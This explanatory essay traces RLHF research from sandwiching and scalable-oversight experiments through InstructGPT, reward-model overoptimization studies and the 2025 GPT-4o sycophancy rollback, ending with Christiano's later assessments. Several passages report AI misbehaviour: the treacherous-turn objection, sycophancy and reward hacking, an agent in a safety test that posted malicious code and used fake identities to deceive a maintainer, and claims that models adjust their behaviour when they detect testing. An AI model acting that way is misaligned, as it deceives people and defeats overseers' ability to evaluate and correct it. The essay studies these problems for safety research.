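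Recchia and colleagues then ran a tougher test. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had generated to help them check its answer. That half scored 73% and the other half 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants' research made them more confident in its answer on average. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

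The help in this experiment wasn't very good. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions would point a novice toward the right answer. The kind of help seems to matter a lot. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts. But people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In an earlier, longer version of their paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reported that reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though not overall.

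Debate develops that last idea by having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) that reading a debate about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser didn't help. This is better news for human supervision, but the adviser was instructed to defend the false answer half the time, so trusting it could never have worked. GPT-5.2 got about 85% of the questions right before seeing any debate, so people would probably have done far better by asking it than by judging the debates. A useful method of supervision eventually has to beat asking the model directly.

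Cotra wanted the supervision to train a model, but most of these experiments only measured people's answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to her proposal. Its system asks a non-expert a long series of simple questions about a website and turns the replies into a professional specification. With GPT-5, the specifications met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. The researchers also used users' feedback to train the system by reinforcement learning. But most of the users were simulated by a language model that could see the full requirements. The experiment is mainly about helping people express what they want, which is easier than helping them judge work they don't understand.

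### Objections to the proposal

Cotra discussed several objections in the essay. The most serious is that a capable model with its own goals might only pretend to be helpful. It might behave well during training because it recognizes that it is being trained, and then cause harm afterward. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. Human feedback would reward the pretense just as it rewards real helpfulness.

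Cotra accepted that this was a weakness, but replied that no equally practical line of research addressed the problem directly. Cotra argued that milder deception would probably appear first in weaker models, and that people with experience of training such models would be well placed to study it. Cotra also argued that much of the risk came from more ordinary failures. The argument about milder deception assumes that models will deceive people clumsily before they can do it well, which is plausible, but Cotra had no way to demonstrate it in 2021.

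The proposal also looks a lot like product development. Cotra answered this objection by saying that a company trying to make money would scale up its models, pick easy tasks and hire the best available labelers, while sandwiching rules out the best labelers on purpose. This defends sandwiching well but applies less well to the summarization paper, for which OpenAI hired and trained the best labelers it could.

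Cotra noted that Paul Christiano, who led the summarization work, was motivated by long-term risks from AI. She thought it "reasonably likely" that, without him, nobody would have published a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so. Nobody can check this guess, and a speedup of about a year is a fairly modest claim for a paper that Cotra considered one of the best examples of its kind.

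Wentworth thought the most likely failure was that human feedback would produce work that only looked good to the supervisors. Wentworth compared this to a business owner who knows no law hiring a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Even after centuries of practice, Wentworth argued, such pairs usually write worse contracts than one person with both kinds of knowledge. Wentworth expected the most impressive demonstrations to avoid this problem rather than solve it. Cotra agreed that it was a major problem but thought that attempts at sandwiching could lead to solutions, and that too few people had tried for anyone to know how hard it was. The later experiments give Wentworth some support, since participants in several of them accepted confident wrong answers.

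Yudkowsky's comments were much more positive than Cotra had expected. He was mainly concerned that nobody could locate GPT-3's medical knowledge or make the model apply it, and that training a black box from the outside would leave this unsolved. The summarization paper "didn't poke at the internals", he wrote, but had at least found an efficient way to apply outside pressure. If Open Philanthropy passed over another proposal that good, he would look for other funders, possibly including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked.

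Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, worried that getting good medical advice out of GPT-3 would take a lot of engineering irrelevant to alignment. He preferred to work directly on making GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra replied that people pursuing honesty would probably correct mistakes that humans can already spot and neglect tasks where the model knows more than they do. Hubinger hadn't considered this and came away more convinced. They also agreed that the summarization paper was a good example of what they wanted.

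### Summarizing whole books

In September 2021, OpenAI tried a task that labelers couldn't easily check. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize entire novels, which take many hours to read. Six of the seven authors had worked on the 2020 paper. They divided the task into steps. The model summarized short sections, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. Labelers wrote and compared summaries for one step at a time, so nobody had to read a whole book to train the model.

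For the final test, people did read the books, 40 popular titles published in 2020. They rated the best model's summaries 6 out of 7 roughly 5% of the time and 5 out of 7 about 15% of the time. Human-written summaries averaged about 6. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Cotra had suggested splitting up tasks as one aid for sandwiching, and here it made supervision practical. But someone judging one section alone can't know whether a detail that looks minor there will matter later in the plot.

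### InstructGPT

OpenAI later used the summarization method to train models to follow general instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the result, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wrote that their method followed the one Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues had used for story continuations and summaries. Four of the 2020 paper's nine authors (Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano) also co-wrote this one.

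The InstructGPT team started from GPT-3 and kept the three steps of the 2020 pipeline: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model trained on comparisons, and PPO. It also kept the KL penalty to limit overoptimization. The team screened about 40 contractors for agreement with the researchers and for care with sensitive material, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

InstructGPT's inputs were very different from those in the summarization paper. Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's paid service, who wanted stories, answers, lists of ideas, rewritten text and much else. Only about 4% of the requests were for summaries. The labelers also wrote some prompts to get the process started.

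Labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, instead of comparing two. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine outputs give 36 comparisons for one reading of the prompt. These pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together with pairs from other prompts, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The team therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses, using the same loss for each pair as in 2020.

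Labelers preferred outputs from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and 71% of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Labelers also preferred outputs from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Small models trained on feedback had shown a similar advantage over larger ones in 2020.

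The 2022 experiments also help with two doubts about the summarization paper. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of the labelers who trained it. Unlike in the summarization paper, the supervised model's demonstrations included answers written by hired labelers, and labelers still preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model of the same size roughly 70% of the time. This comparison is fairer, but not entirely fair, because the team didn't spend equal labor on demonstrations and rankings.

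On tasks where the answer should come only from the text in the prompt, InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3, 21% of the time compared with 41%. Labelers can catch this kind of error by rereading the prompt. But they have no such text to check when a customer asks about a rash, the situation Cotra started from.

Training on feedback also made the model worse at some things GPT-3 could already do, including answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. To limit the damage, the team added a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text:

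average of R(x, y) + γ · average of log π_RL(z)

R(x, y) is the 2020 reward, including the KL penalty, z is a passage of pretraining text, and γ sets how much that text counts. The extra term recovered much of the lost performance, though InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on some of the tests. The researchers also tried a simpler fix, raising the KL penalty's weight β, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on two of the reading tests.

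## Later measurements of overoptimization and the authors' later views, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, Gao and colleagues traced the rise and fall in quality much more closely than the 2020 team could, by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human labelers. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to choose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those choices, then optimized policies against the proxies. Because gold scores cost almost nothing to compute, the researchers could track both proxy and gold scores far past the point where quality began to fall.

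One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Picking the best of 10 answers with a 12-million-parameter proxy gave "A sponge". Picking the best of 100 gave a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Results for a single prompt vary erratically, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

### Where the curves peak

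Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. A policy 9 nats away has d = 3. They fitted one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning, with the starting policy's score set to 0:

| Method | Gold score | Peak | Score at the peak | Back to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | d = α/β |
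| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | β·e^(α/β − 1) | d = e^(α/β) |

Here α and β are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods, and β measures how strongly overoptimization lowers the score. The 2020 paper used the same letter for a different quantity, the KL penalty weight, which Gao and colleagues set to zero in most of their runs.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-N and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning, which gives the distances in the table. The best-of-N curve loses all its gains by the time the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times (e²). As in 2020, reinforcement learning used more KL divergence to make the same progress, so these distances don't show that it is safer than best-of-N. When the researchers plotted gold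 scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, because its slope is infinite there.

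Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Then the expected gold score of a response with proxy score s is

s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed most of the decline in the gold score to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's errors are no longer random. In 2020, the policy 250 nats from the supervised model had failed in much the same way.

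### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, α stayed about the same at every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. The location of the peak depends exponentially on the ratio α/β, so raising the ratio from 2 to 3, for example, would move the peak from about 7 nats to about 55.

More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below it, the proxies barely beat chance, and larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. The 2020 project used nearly 65,000, well above the threshold.

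Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy for both, although a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was capable of working out how its reward model scored responses and deliberately deceiving it. The researchers warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

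They tested the KL penalty, which the 2020 paper had used as a remedy for overoptimization. At any given distance from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. This fits the mathematics of the penalty, which favors policies that collect the most proxy reward per nat of distance, including reward that comes from the proxy's mistakes. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

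The 2020 penalty therefore probably helped by limiting how far the policies moved, and there is little reason to think it led to better summaries at a given distance. It is still practical, because if a policy settles, nobody has to choose when to stop training. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their finding about the penalty could depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits each update, which somewhat restrained their runs without a penalty.

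They also used the formula to estimate how much collecting fresh comparisons during training would help, as the 2020 team had done between rounds. If developers retrain the reward model k times at equal distances along the way, the final gold score should rise by βd log k. That calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the researchers didn't test it.

A synthetic judge is limited because its own mistakes count as correct. When the researchers picked the best of 30,000 answers to the riddle, they got a definition of a pothole, which the gold reward model scored slightly higher than "A sponge". The gold and proxy reward models also came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that this experiment can't detect. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that they measured the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually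 want.

### Removing the reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy on comparisons, without a separate reward model to overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied overoptimization in three of these methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, which differ mainly in the shape of the loss. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the 2020 Reddit data with seven strengths of KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries.

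With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell, as in earlier studies. Under a loose constraint, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the comparisons, then got worse as training continued. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B model held up better, especially with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

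The likely cause is that the loss rewards a model for making the preferred summary more probable relative to the rejected one, which the model can do while making both less probable. The lost probability can then shift to text that nobody has compared. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, accuracy on the comparisons did not predict the win rate, so someone monitoring only the training statistics would have had no good way to tell when to stop.

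The judge, GPT-4, is not human, but it had no part in training these models, so the decline is not an artifact of optimizing against it. Correcting for summary length did not remove the decline.

### How much optimization the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but couldn't fit a clean rule to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true values of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n independent draws is then, on average, about σ√(2 log n) better than a typical one when n is large. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different responses and, in this model, reveals nothing about the rest. However cleverly someone uses the comparisons, the improvement can't exceed

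σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. As long as K is the smaller term, further optimization can help. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and the policy risks chasing errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend setting K near log(pM).

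Because the recommended divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, collecting ten times as many would justify only 2.3 more nats. For the 64,832 comparisons collected in 2020, it would be about 11 nats even if p were 1, the maximum. The final policies reached 14 and 18 nats. This is another reason to suspect they were slightly past their best point, but the evidence is weak because some of PPO's divergence comes from changes that don't affect the reward, and the formula describes growth better than it sets an exact limit.

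To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the best gold score that each proxy could achieve with best-of-N on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and was clearly worse only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

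They selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, and did not train any policies or test human preferences. The test prompts were new, so every improvement depended on the proxy generalizing from other prompts, which the theory represents with a single number, p. The rule is a useful starting point for choosing a KL budget, but developers would still need to check the outputs.

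### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

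Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group sycophancy, wordiness and overoptimization together because in each case training raises a score but moves the model away from what the developers wanted. They extend the idea to scores from AI judges and to automatic checks, such as a math checker that accepts a right answer with invented reasoning. The 2025 GPT-4o update belongs in this group, but its error was at least partly in the human feedback itself. People saw the new responses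 and preferred them, so collecting more of the same feedback might have made things worse. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, the reward model predicted people's preferences badly, and showing people the summaries exposed the problem.

That makes the case closer to the copied sentences of 2019, which labelers also liked, and to the second gap that Gao and colleagues left out of their experiment. OpenAI also changed what it was rewarding and didn't report how quality varied with the amount of optimization, so nobody outside the company can tell whether lighter training on the same signals would have produced a better model, as it did with the summaries.

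Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the 2020 paper who had left OpenAI by then, welcomed the company's explanation but called it "risky" to use thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Lowe in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, complained that OpenAI had not promised to stop using such data as a reward. The company did promise to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when its metrics look good.

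### Christiano's defense of the work

Paul Christiano published a much longer assessment, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Christiano (2023) argued that researchers needed a working version of human feedback before they could learn much about how it fails. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training a model on costly human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in the deeper problems that might follow. He also thought that more ambitious methods, such as debate, would need the same machinery.

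Christiano accepted that the work had probably sped up AI development, which he considered a downside. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by roughly a matter of days. But he doubted that holding back RLHF would have made anyone much safer. He argued that people would have underestimated language models for longer, then caught up faster once they noticed.

The most forceful reply came from a commenter who saw much greater harm, estimating that ChatGPT had done as much to accelerate AI as $10 billion of investment and crediting most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought that success owed more to the free chat interface and to improvements in the underlying models that the public hadn't yet noticed. He thought ordinary supervised training on good conversations would have produced nearly the same reaction.

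The commenter later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a counterexample. It had apparently been released without RLHF, and it behaved so erratically that the commenter considered it commercially unviable. But outsiders were guessing about how Microsoft had trained it, which weakens the evidence. A comparison between two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT doesn't settle the question either. The later one used PPO, and the earlier one used supervised training on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. Both models depended on human feedback, so the difference between them can at most show what reinforcement learning added.

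Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano readily accepted that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total that large. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The commenter still thought the extra money was unusually harmful, because more of it would go directly toward building advanced AI.

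Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits. This answers the objection, but his own argument is somewhat weakened because he minimized the harm partly by saying that others would soon have done the same thing, which would shrink the benefits too.

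Christiano was most convinced by a related objection, that most of the research meant to build on RLHF hadn't worked well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. If so, safety researchers gained less from having the method early than he had hoped.

### His warning in 2026

By November 2026, Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was much more worried. At the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be in charge and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen opposing the US military.

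In *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026), Field reported that both men regarded RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". Training rewards a model for high scores, which it may be able to get without helping anyone, and more capable models are learning to game the scoring. As an example, Christiano described a safety test in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project, then created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The agent deceived a person to complete a task, but the test doesn't show which part of its training produced that behavior, so the incident is weaker evidence about RLHF specifically.

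The warning partly continues views Christiano held in 2023, when he already expected simple human feedback to run into serious trouble eventually and considered it an open question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers before anyone could prevent it. The biggest change was in how soon he expected very powerful systems. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development didn't slow down, and the risk of a takeover in that time at around 10%. These are personal estimates that experiments on reward models cannot confirm.

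Christiano told Patel that better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help with the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thought no existing approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He had given one reason in Toronto, where he said that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behavior to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The 2020 team could measure overoptimization because its policies wrote the same bad summaries whether or not anyone was testing them.
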